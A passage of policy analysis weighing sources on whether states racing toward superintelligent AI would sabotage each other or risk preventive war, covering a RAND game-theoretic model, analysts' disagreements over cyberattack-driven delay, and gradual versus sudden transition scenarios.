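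In the simplest version of Root's game-theoretic model, also from RAND, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This is limited evidence of how likely sabotage is, because the equilibrium follows from the payoffs Root chose. It shows what two states would do if sabotage benefited them as much as he assumes.

Delaney thinks a determined China could cause serious delay without using nuclear weapons, and that the United States would strongly prefer to avoid a major war. Burdette and Demelash doubt that leaders would believe they could use force without starting a war that destroyed them anyway. Better evidence on how much delay cyberattacks can cause would help settle this remaining factual disagreement, because leaders who could covertly delay a rival by six months would not need to be so confident about surviving a war.

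Sources also disagree about how suddenly AI will change the balance of power. *Infinite Potential*'s Two Moonshots scenario gives officials a 12-month deadline, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats the transition as many accumulating steps. If the second picture is right, leaders may never see a particular month as their last chance to strike, and a low estimate of the chance of preventive war is easier to defend. But *Promoting Stability* also warns that relying on mutual sabotage could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. A low estimate might no longer hold once governments adopted such a policy.
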